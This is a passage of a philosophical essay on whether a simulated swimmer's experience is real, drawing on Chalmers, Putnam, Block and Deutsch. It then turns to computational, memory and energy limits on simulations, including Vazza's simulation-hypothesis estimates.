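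Chalmers does not regard either argument as conclusive. Someone could say that the coin has powers only within a story, as the wizard Gandalf does, and that a representation of the coin, not the coin itself, affects the users. Chalmers replies that if real data structures already do everything the coin seems to do, there is little reason to add a fictional coin.

A flying dragon is a harder case, because nothing in the computer flies. Chalmers answers that the dragon flies virtually, and he explains the difference using color. A rose is red, roughly, because it normally causes reddish experiences in people who look at it. The data structure for a virtual rose isn't red in this sense, since someone who opened the computer would see only circuits. The rose is virtually red because it causes reddish experiences in people wearing headsets, which is the normal way to see virtual things. Similarly,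 a simulated swim would be a real event in which someone moves virtually through virtual water, even if it is not a swim.

### Kittens, calculators and swims

Chalmers thinks some things remain what they are in virtual form. A virtual library is a library, and a virtual calculator is a calculator if the program simulates its workings as well as its appearance, but a virtual kitten is not a kitten. His test for organizational invariants, which include adding but not swimming, is whether something depends only on the pattern of causes. He widens this test to include people's mental states, so a virtual X is an X if being an X depends only on those two things. By the wider test, virtual boredom is boredom and a virtual philosopher is a philosopher, as long as the right mental states are present.

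Philip Brey had proposed a narrower rule, that only institutional things such as money, which exist through social agreement, stay the same in virtual form. Chalmers accepts that most institutional things do, but argues that calculators and boredom also do, though neither is institutional.

Chalmers thinks actions pass the wider test too, because whether something is an action plausibly depends on causes and mental states. The simulated swimmer decides to pull harder, the decision changes the stroke, and the stroke moves the simulated body forward. On his account, the swimmer has really done something, even if it has not really swum.

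In *Virtual Realism* (2019), Beisbart argues that if Chalmers's view is sound, it should also apply to the objects in scientific simulations. A storm in a weather model would then be a real digital object, even though nobody experiences it through a headset. Chalmers could accept this, since a digital storm need not be an actual storm. But then the simulated swim is no more real than simulated weather, and it counts as an action only because somebody intends it.

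### Make-believe

Fictionalists think virtual swims happen only in a fiction. McDonnell and Wildman (2020), in *Virtual Reality*, base their version on Kendall Walton's theory, which treats a fiction as a prop for imagining. When children agree that tree stumps are bears, every stump makes it true in their game that a bear is there. The images and sounds in a headset would similarly be props for imagining swimming, so "she is swimming" would be true in the game and false outside it. McDonnell and Wildman say their account explains virtual worlds with the same theory as other representational works, and describes the experience of using virtual worlds better than realism does.

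Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, is closer to Chalmers. He agrees that users change something real in the computer, but he points out how much every virtual object leaves out. A desk calculator can also hold down papers, spread marmalade on toast or short-circuit when someone spills orange juice on it, and no virtual calculator does all of this. In a shooting gallery from a programming tutorial, the laser hits or misses depending on whether a straight line from the player's viewpoint crosses the target. A weak real laser emits about 3 × 10¹⁶ photons per second, roughly 3,000 times the number of calculations a 2018 computer could do in that time, by Juul's generous estimate. He argues that some details will always be missing, however many programmers add, so every virtual object is partly fictional, or what he calls half-real.

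Leaving things out does not by itself make something fictional. A toy boat has no engine or crew, but it really floats. Juul's point applies when people treat an object as standing for a more complete one. If a virtual calculator has working buttons and no battery, it really adds, but its battery is fictional. Likewise, a program might calculate the drag on the swimmer's palms without simulating any water molecules. The swimmer's impression of pushing against something could then be correct, but a belief that it was made of molecules would be false.

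Fictionalists also have to explain how virtual actions can do real harm, as when one user gropes another's avatar. *Virtual fictional actions* offers a fictionalist explanation, which is that users act as characters or actors within the fiction. Stage actors can similarly do each other real harm while playing a scene.

In his essay *Virtual Selves*, J. David Velleman argued that users of virtual worlds literally perform fictional actions with fictional bodies, a position between realism and make-believe. A child playing at being a lion can declare that there is a river ahead and that the lion has jumped over it, and the child does not really want to eat antelope. A user of a virtual world has to look to find out what lies ahead, may try to jump the river and fall in, and acts on their own beliefs and desires rather than ones invented for the avatar. Velleman's reasons apply at least as well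 to the simulated swimmer, who cannot make the lake warm by declaring it warm and who kicks to get somewhere. So even if the swim is fictional, somebody may really be performing it.

### A swimmer with no other body

A headset wearer has a physical body in the living room as well as a virtual one in the lake. Chalmers admits that the sense of one's own body is an especially awkward case for him, because the experience of the virtual body is closely connected with that of the physical one. He mentions an experiment in which users feel that they have a very long arm. He suggests that they may be correctly perceiving a long virtual arm, but that they can also attend to their ordinary arm. The simulated swimmer has only a simulated arm, so this conflict cannot arise.

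Make-believe also describes a headset user better than a simulated mind. The user can imagine a physical lake while knowing that they are at home, but a mind that has never been outside the simulation is not pretending that its water is some other water. Engineers watching the program might use it as a prop to imagine a lake, but what they imagine does not determine whether the simulated swimmer's own experience is correct.

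A swimmer living in a simulation may not really do anything. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would stimulate people's brains so that they seemed to write a great novel or make a friend while they floated in a tank. He thought people should refuse to plug in, partly because they want to do things and not just experience doing them. Chalmers replies that someone has programmed the experiences in Nozick's machine in advance, whereas in virtual reality the user's choices affect what happens, and a person can write an actual novel there.

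The replayed swim has the same defect as Nozick's machine. The swimmer's decision to kick doesn't cause any movement, so the swimmer only seems to act, even if Chalmers is right about virtual actions.

Chalmers is more hesitant about dreams. One could identify the water in a dream with events in the sleeper's brain, but the water then depends on the dreamer's own mind, and ordinary dreamers wrongly believe they are in physical space. By contrast, the simulated lake and the swimmer's brain are separate parts of the program, so the lake's waves could continue if the swimmer fell asleep on the shore.

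### What the swimmer means by "water"

Whether the swimmer is mistaken depends partly on what the swimmer's thoughts are about. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagined people who have always been brains in a vat, with a computer supplying all their sensations. He argued that a word refers to something only if the speaker has the right connection with it. An ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand has not drawn Churchill, because it has no such connection with him. The brains have no such connection with trees, so their word "tree" cannot refer to trees. Putnam suggested that it might refer to the features of the program that cause their experiences of trees. If so, their thought "there is a tree in front of me" can be true.

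A swimmer who has always lived in the simulation learned the word "water" from simulated lakes and rain. By Putnam's reasoning, the word may refer to whatever fills those lakes, and "swimming" to moving through it, so the thought "I am swimming" may be true. Chalmers similarly argued in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) that people who had spent their lives in a perfect simulation would be right to believe in tables, and that their tables would be digital objects. Finding this out would not show that there were no tables, just as finding out that water is H₂O did not show that there was no water.

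A simulated copy of a woman who grew up beside a lake would have learned the word "swimming" from real water. If she woke up in a simulated lake without being told where she was, her thought "I am swimming" would therefore be false. After fifty years there, the word might refer to swimming in simulated water, much as English settlers in America came to use "robin" for a different bird. Chalmers thinks an experienced headset user who said "I am swimming" would mean virtual swimming, so that person could be right from the start.

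Distance is a further difficulty, because the swimmer may think the lake is 50 meters across, but nothing in the chip travels 50 meters when the swimmer crosses it. Chalmers relies here on spatial functionalism, which defines distance by its causal role. Nearby things tend to affect each other, and things usually move between two places by passing through those in between. Positions in the simulated lake play this role for the swimmer, so what a lifelong inhabitant calls 50 meters could really be that distance, in the inhabitant's sense of the word. Someone who thinks distance is more than a causal role will say that the swimmer feels movement where there is none. Chalmers defends his account in *The Virtual as the Digital*, replying to Alyssa Ney and Eric Schwitzgebel on how space is related to consciousness. If Chalmers's account is wrong, Putnam's point about words is not enough to make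 the swimmer's experience of moving correct.

### Would simulated water feel different?

If what the swimmer's experience refers to can change, how the water feels might change too. Ned Block's *Inverted Earth* (1990) describes a thought experiment that tests such ideas. A traveler goes to a planet where everything has the opposite color, so the sky is yellow, and people call that color "blue". Before the journey, scientists secretly give the traveler lenses that also reverse colors. The two reversals cancel out, so the sky looks just as it did at home. After many years there, the traveler's word "blue" refers to yellow, as the local people's does, but the sky has looked the same throughout.

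The copy of the woman from the lakeside is a similar case. Over fifty years, her word "water" may come to refer to simulated water instead of real water, but her simulated brain still receives the same kinds of signals from each swimming stroke. It is hard to see when or why the water would start to feel different.

Fred Dretske would not have accepted this. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), he argued that what an experience is like depends on what the brain's states have the function of indicating, and that they get this function from their history. Two simulated swimmers with identical brains and signals might then have different feelings if only one was copied from a person outside the simulation. Neither could notice the difference. This would be at least as strange as the unnoticed switching in Chalmers's replacement cases, because nothing now happening in the computer would explain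 the difference.

Naive realists, who think that perceiving something partly consists of the thing itself, would also count swimming in real water and swimming in simulated water as different experiences, even if no swimmer could tell the two apart. Block's example gives better grounds for thinking that a change of reference alone makes no difference to how the water feels to the swimmer.

Knowing that an environment is virtual might change how it looks. Chalmers says that cars in a rear-view mirror look to drivers as if they are behind them, but would look as if they were ahead to someone who knew nothing of mirrors. He thinks experienced headset users likewise come to see virtual objects as virtual, especially if they can walk through them. His evidence is his own impression and that of most people he has asked, and a critic can reply that drivers only judge that the cars are behind them.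 If he is right, a woman copied into a simulation might see a lake there differently once she learned where she was. Someone who had always lived in the simulation and learned the same thing would have no other kind of water to compare it with.

The swimmer's feelings could therefore be the same whether or not they are accurate. If those feelings represent a physical lake, or movement through physical space, the swimmer has an illusion of an action that the chip cannot perform. If Putnam's reasoning applies to a lifelong inhabitant and Chalmers is right about virtual actions and space, the swimmer correctly experiences an action in the running program. The chip still does not swim, but its switching transistors make up the simulated stroke, much as moving molecules make up a stroke in a lake.

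## Which physical limits of the hardware do bound simulated experience?

If functionalism is true and the simulated swimmer is conscious, the chip's lack of limbs and living tissue does not rule out any experience. The remaining limits concern what a machine can compute, and with how much time, memory and energy. Some of these limits restrict what the swimmer can experience, while others affect only how long the engineers wait for the program to finish.

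### Worlds with other laws

Since the simulated world can have its own laws, a programmer could let the swimmer's arms push against air as strongly as against water. The swimmer could then fly and receive matching signals from the skin and inner ear.

In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch argues that a machine could in principle produce any sensation a human being is capable of having. A flight simulator on the ground cannot make its pilot weightless, because nothing blocks gravity. But Deutsch says a machine could bypass the pilot's sense organs and send the nerves the signals they would carry during free fall. The simulated swimmer is an easier case than a living person, because the swimmer's inner ear is also simulated.

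Deutsch also imagines a simulator that shows the view from an aircraft flying faster than light. No such aircraft could exist, but the simulator is an ordinary physical object, and a second simulator running the same program would reproduce the experience of sitting in the first. The pilot's experience therefore always fits some physically possible situation. Similarly, a swimmer who rose out of the lake could suspect a hidden engine, and the experience would not prove that a law of nature had failed.

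To simulate a lake with four spatial dimensions, the program stores four numbers for each position instead of three, and it finds the distance between two points by adding up four squared differences and taking the square root. A computer can do this easily, but a copied human brain may not be able to register the result. A human eye focuses a three-dimensional scene onto a flat sheet of receptors, and a four-dimensional eye would need a solid block of them. If the programmer kept the flat sheet and showed the swimmer one three-dimensional slice of the lake, a fish that swam off in the fourth direction would seem to shrink and vanish.

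To see more than slices, the swimmer would need new receptors and a brain organized to use them. The amputees' success in learning an impossible wrist movement suggests that brains can adapt to some extent, but that change involved one joint in ordinary space. The limit on what the swimmer can see comes from the copied brain, so a better chip would not remove it.

### Slow computers

A simulation is closed if it receives nothing from outside while it runs. Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, points out that a computer can run a closed simulation arbitrarily slowly without anyone inside being able to tell.

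Suppose the program needs 10¹⁸ operations for each simulated second and the machine performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Each simulated second then takes 1,000 seconds to compute, so a simulated ten-minute swim takes 600,000 seconds, or about 6.9 days.

The swimmer cannot detect the slowdown by looking at a watch or counting waves, because the watch, the waves and the swimmer's thoughts all slow down by the same factor, and a closed simulation contains nothing that keeps its old pace. Engineers could even switch the machine off for a year in the middle of a stroke. If they kept the stored values, the program would continue the stroke from where it stopped.

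Deutsch proposes a similar method for a living brain connected to a computer. A nerve cell that has just fired cannot fire again for about a millisecond, so the computer has at least that long to work out the next signal. If the computer needs longer, it slows or stops the whole brain until the signal is ready. The user might have what feels like a five-minute experience and come out to find that years have passed.

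Speed matters once the simulated mind deals with the outside world. On the illustrative machine, an engineer's three-second question would last only three simulated milliseconds for the swimmer unless the computer stored it and played it back slowly. A three-second answer would take 50 minutes to come out. The two could still exchange letters, but conversation would be impractical.

The robot in a real pool has a worse problem, since nobody can slow down the water. A wave that takes half a second to break over the robot's arm would last half a millisecond of simulated time, long enough for each simulated nerve fiber to fire about once. The mind would feel a flick at most, and the arm would have sunk before any command reached it. A slow chip can therefore prevent a mind from experiencing swimming in physical water, even though the same chip could give it the whole experience in simulated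 water.

### A computer made of sand

Salom uses the idea that speed is irrelevant to argue against the view that classical physics is enough to explain consciousness. If it is enough, he argues, then two beings that behave alike are either both conscious or both not. A computer could then control a conscious android, and could later simulate the android's body and surroundings too. Since the simulation doesn't interact with anything outside it, even the slowest general-purpose computer would be fast enough.

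Salom chooses a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time by following fixed rules. His version is a wind-driven wooden device that presses X's and O's into the sand of a huge beach. A million of the symbols could serve as a screen on which visitors watch the android, with a new picture for every tenth of a simulated second. Salom suggests that each picture might take a thousand years, so a ten-minute swim would take six million years.

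Salom then changes the device so that it writes each new state on a fresh row of sand and leaves the old rows in place. When the run is over, he replaces the device with another that only copies the finished rows, one after another, farther down the beach. The second device shifts the sand in the same way as the first, so he concludes that it must produce the same experience. A brain would then have no more power to produce experience than writing down a very long number does. He finds this absurd, infers that classical physics cannot be enough, and hopes that quantum mechanics will do better.

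A functionalist who accepts that one processor can run a mind has to accept that a sand computer can too. Chalmers had already allowed that marks on paper could have the right organization. It is hard to believe that a beach could contain someone who feels cold, but Block's example of the population of China is hard to believe in the same way.

The copying device, by contrast, only plays back a recording. Salom admits that the two devices compute different things, but he considers this irrelevant because the sand moves in the same way. For a functionalist, the cause of the movement is what matters, as in the dispute over Maudlin's Olympia.

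Salom also describes an awkward case between computing and copying. Someone puts the computing device back at the first row without smoothing the sand, so every symbol it presses is already there. He doubts that a device that changes nothing could produce experience. But ordinary computers often replace a value with the same value. In the two-variable system, x and y are both 1 at steps 2 and 3, yet the registers still compute between those steps, because different values at step 2 would have given a different result.

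A functionalist can also reject Salom's starting point, since an ideal lookup table would behave like a person without having a person's organization. The sand computer does follow from functionalism, so anyone who finds it incredible has some reason to doubt the theory. The claim about writing down a number would be far more damaging, but functionalists can avoid it by rejecting either of these steps.

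### Running out of states

A memory of n bits can be in at most 2ⁿ states. In a deterministic program, each state fixes the next one, so a closed simulation that runs long enough must return to an earlier state and then repeat everything that followed it. The two-variable system with its input held at 1 has four states and starts again after four steps.

A memory of 10¹⁶ bits has roughly 10 to the power of 3 × 10¹⁵ states. A simulation could fall into a loop long before it had passed through all of them, but it need not do so within any period that matters to engineers. The limit matters more for a mind that is meant to live forever. Such a mind could have only a finite number of different experiences. It would not notice the repetition, because returning to an earlier state erases every memory formed since.

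Engineers could avoid this loop by adding memory as the simulation runs, as Deutsch assumes when he gives his machine unlimited blank disks. Random numbers from outside could also break the loop, but the same individual states would still recur, in a different order.

The host's memory also limits how large a world the swimmer can explore in full detail. Aaronson notes in *On whether we're living in a simulation* that a computer built in our universe has to fit inside it, so any universe it simulates will presumably take fewer bits to describe than ours.

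### The cost of quantum processes

An ordinary computer runs out of memory much faster if it has to simulate quantum processes exactly. A quantum particle with two possible states can be in a combination of both. To describe n such particles in general, the computer needs a complex number, called an amplitude, for each of the 2ⁿ ways to assign one of the two states to each particle. Each amplitude takes 16 bytes at the usual precision.

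| Particles | Amplitudes | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 18 petabytes |
| 51 | about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | about 36 petabytes |
| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | about 3 × 10⁹¹ bytes |

A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so 50 particles already need a very large data center, and each extra particle doubles the memory required. For 300 particles, the number of bytes would exceed the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

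Three things make this limit less severe. A computer can recalculate amplitudes when it needs them instead of storing them all. This saves memory but takes enormously longer, though nobody inside a closed simulation would notice the wait. A quantum computer could represent the 50 particles with 50 quantum bits, or qubits. Many quantum systems are also simple enough to simulate without tracking every amplitude.

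Most functionalists expect that a description of neurons and their signals is enough for a mind, and such a description contains no quantum amplitudes. The swimmer's skin does not detect them either. The extra computation becomes unavoidable if the swimmer gets out of the lake and builds a quantum computer. If that machine factors a very large number, the swimmer can check the answer by multiplying. A made-up answer would be detected, so the host has to find the factors somehow.

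### Could the swimmer notice the rounding?

Space and time may be continuous in our world, but a digital computer stores each position to a limited number of digits. In the standard 64-bit format, neighboring positions near the far side of a 50-meter lake are about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ meters apart, a few times the width of a proton and far too small a gap for a swimmer to feel.

But small rounding errors can grow, and in time they might change where every ripple goes. The swimmer would not notice, because a lake with different ripples is still a lake and there is no exact version to compare it with. A steady bias would be easier to detect. If rounding added a little energy to the water at each step, the lake would slowly warm up for no reason, and a careful inhabitant could measure the warming. Salom also allows that simulated beings might eventually notice flaws caused by limited precision.

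Physicists have asked what such flaws would look like in our own universe. If a program placed everything on a cubic grid, space would differ slightly from one direction to another. Silas Beane and colleagues proposed looking for a trace of the grid in the directions from which the most energetic cosmic rays arrive. McCabe (2004), in *Universe creation on a computer*, argues more generally that observation could refute the hypothesis that our universe runs on a digital computer.

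The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has argued that a grid of bits would not reproduce the symmetries of special relativity, under which the laws of physics are the same for observers moving at different steady speeds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies, in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, that work on quantum gravity suggests any bounded region holds a finite amount of information. He estimates that about 10¹²² qubits would describe the observable universe, with smooth space emerging from them as an approximation. He also cites calculations by Jordan, Lee and Preskill showing that a quantum computer can simulate certain theories of particles on a grid so fine that nobody could tell the difference.

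Hossenfelder replied in the comments that she does not claim a simulation is impossible, only that nobody yet knows how to simulate all of known physics. That is correct, but a program that simulates a lake for one swimmer can leave out most of known physics.

Limited precision in the simulated brain could also alter a feeling through rounding. If the same rounding affected the swimmer's memory of how things used to feel, the swimmer might not notice the change. Kanai and Ma left open whether a small error can make a large difference to experience.

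### Environments that no program can produce

Some worlds are impossible to simulate on any computer, however large. Deutsch proves this with a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinities are larger than others.

A program is a finite string of symbols, so someone could in principle number all programs in an endless list. Deutsch keeps only those that go on producing an environment forever. In a simplified version of his argument, each program produces a lake that is either warm or cold each minute, whatever the swimmer does.

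| | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake 1 | **warm** | warm | warm |
| Lake 2 | cold | **cold** | cold |
| Lake 3 | warm | cold | **warm** |
| New lake | cold | warm | cold |

The new lake takes the opposite of each value in bold. It differs from Lake 1 in the first minute, from Lake 2 in the second and from Lake 3 in the third. If this pattern continues, it differs from every lake on the list in at least one minute. Since the list contains every lake that a program can produce, no program can produce the new one. Deutsch calls such environments "Cantgotu environments", after Cantor, Gödel and Turing. Joining a hundred different machines together would not remove the limit, because the combination is just another machine with its own list.

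No program can produce the new lake. A program that tried to do so by running program 1 for one minute, program 2 for two minutes and so on, reversing the result each time, would first have to remove from the list every program that eventually gets stuck and produces nothing more. Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will stop or run forever. This particular selection is also impossible, because if a program could make it, the program for the new lake would itself be on the list, perhaps as number 5,000, and in minute 5,000 its lake would have to be the opposite of itself.

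Deutsch stresses that these environments contain no new sensations. The new lake is only warm or cold, and a computer can produce both. He imagines a jaded user of virtual reality whom a genie takes to such a place. Each time the user guesses which program is running, the environment eventually does something that program would not produce. But some longer program always fits everything that has happened so far, so the user can never prove that no program is running.

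The argument therefore rules out very little that a swimmer could live through. A program can store and play back any finite list of warm and cold minutes, even if the list is the start of an endless sequence that no program can produce. For a magic fish that correctly answers every question about whether a program will stop, a computer could store the right answers to the first thousand questions if someone supplied them, but it could not guarantee right answers to every question the swimmer might ask. The swimmer can never have a whole endless life in such a world, or a world that would have responded in the right way to every choice.

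### Non-computable brains

The mathematician Roger Penrose thinks brains do something no computer can do. If he is right, a program could not copy the swimmer, and the swimmer's surroundings would hardly matter.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose used a theorem of Kurt Gödel to argue that the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can calculate. Gödel's theorem applies to any consistent set of rules for proving statements about whole numbers, if the rules are strong enough and a computer could apply them. For any such set, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose claimed that human mathematicians can nevertheless see that this statement is true, so their thinking cannot consist of following those rules. He looked for the physical processes responsible in a future theory of quantum gravity.

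The usual objection is that Gödel's statement is guaranteed to be true only if the rules never lead to a contradiction. If a mathematician's brain followed a very complicated set of rules, the mathematician might be unable to identify them, let alone be sure they were consistent. Mathematicians also make mistakes and sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. So a program could describe how they think even though none of them could see that its Gödel statement was true.

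Aaronson thinks quantum gravity is more likely to explain why nature is computable than to provide an exception. He says that, when asked for an example of uncomputable physics, Penrose cites a 1980s paper by Geroch and Hartle. Some approaches to quantum gravity add up contributions from every possible four-dimensional shape of space and time, and no program can always tell whether two such shapes are equivalent. A commenter on Aaronson's post replies that this shows only that one way of doing the calculation is uncomputable, and that another might be computable. Aaronson adds that many imagined machines for solving uncomputable problems would need so much energy in so small a space that they would collapse into black holes.

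Both sides rely on an unfinished theory. But Penrose's argument also requires that nature contain uncomputable processes and that brains use them, and there is no good evidence for either. Salom, who also thinks classical physics cannot explain consciousness, says experiments have not supported the theory Penrose developed with the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. Even if Penrose is right about brains, the limit applies only to computers, and a machine that used the same physical process as the brain might still have a mind.

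### How much energy would it take?

Computing also uses energy. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza asked whether the energy needed would allow our universe to be a simulation running in another universe like it.

He first uses the holographic principle, under which the most information a region can hold depends on its surface area. He then multiplies the number of bits by the thermodynamic minimum energy for erasing one bit. This minimum is lower at lower temperatures, so he generously assumes a computer as cold as empty space, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

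| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail | Bits | Energy to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules |
| Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁵² joules |
| Earth, in less detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ m | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ joules |

Vazza calculates that the first simulation would take more energy than the visible universe contains. The second would use up the mass of a star cluster, and about as much again for every step. He based the third simulation's level of detail on observations of high-energy neutrinos, particles that can pass through the planet. Setting it up would take only as much energy as the sun gives off in two minutes, but even a black hole computing at the greatest speed physics allows would need geological ages to calculate one second of it.

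Vazza concludes that the third simulation is implausible "for any purpose". Its slowness would frustrate whoever was running it, but the inhabitants of a closed simulated Earth would not notice, provided that the host universe and the computer lasted long enough. His result about speed therefore limits how the owners could use the simulation without limiting what its inhabitants could feel.

Edge and Brown (2026) replied in a commentary with the same title as Vazza's paper. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a post announcing the commentary, says that Vazza attacks an idea nobody holds. Bostrom, whose 2003 paper started the modern debate, had already written that simulating the universe down to the quantum level was "obviously infeasible". He proposed simulating only enough for the inhabitants not to notice anything wrong. The program could leave out the inside of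 the Earth and fill in microscopic details when someone looked.

The required resources differ enormously. Gwern's *Simulation Inferences* reports Bostrom's rough estimate that simulating a world would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations in total. Vazza's least demanding simulation of Earth needs about 10⁵¹ bits to begin.

Simulating a single swimmer takes far less energy still. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each of the 6 × 10²⁰ operations in the illustrative ten-minute swim erased one bit, the minimum would be slightly under two joules, enough to lift a liter of water less than 20 centimeters. Real computers use vastly more than this minimum, but the minimum itself is far too low to rule out the simulation. Vazza accepts that his argument places no obvious limit on a simulation of one person's brain activity.

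He thinks the reduction in computation disappears when many people share a world, because they have to agree about what they find, and their experiments would soon require a detailed model of the planet. According to the post, he gives no argument for this. The program only has to produce consistent instrument readings, which takes less computation than simulating everything the instruments might have measured. The post is right about most experiments, but Bostrom made an exception for devices that use unseen microscopic processes to produce results people can check, and the swimmer's quantum computer is one. How much the host has to calculate therefore depends on how thoroughly the inhabitants test their world.

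People take in and use only about 10 bits of information per second, but that figure measures the output of a great deal of brain activity. If functionalism is true, the program has to reproduce the organization of that activity, and a stream of 10 bits per second would not be enough to do so. The post therefore goes too far when it suggests, based on this figure, that experience might take little computation.

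The other objection is that a host universe need not have our physics. *Vazza overstates constraints on simulation* (2025), a blog post, points out that Vazza cannot know what computers could do under different laws. Vazza concedes much of this in his paper. He varied six physical constants at random over 20 orders of magnitude and found many combinations that would let a universe simulate his less detailed Earth with reasonable time and power. All of these combinations were very different from ours, and he does not claim that any would allow life. If the host has entirely different laws, he thinks the question is beyond science. He compares us to conscious creatures in *Pac-Man*, who could never work out that our universe has gravity or a third dimension.

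Deutsch is more optimistic about what such creatures could learn. Someone who had always lived inside a game of chess could discover its rules, notice that a chessboard is too simple to think, and infer that their own thoughts must depend on something outside it. Odd rules such as castling might even suggest that the game had a history. But the player could not learn from any of this how much energy was available outside, and without that figure nobody inside can calculate what the host could simulate.
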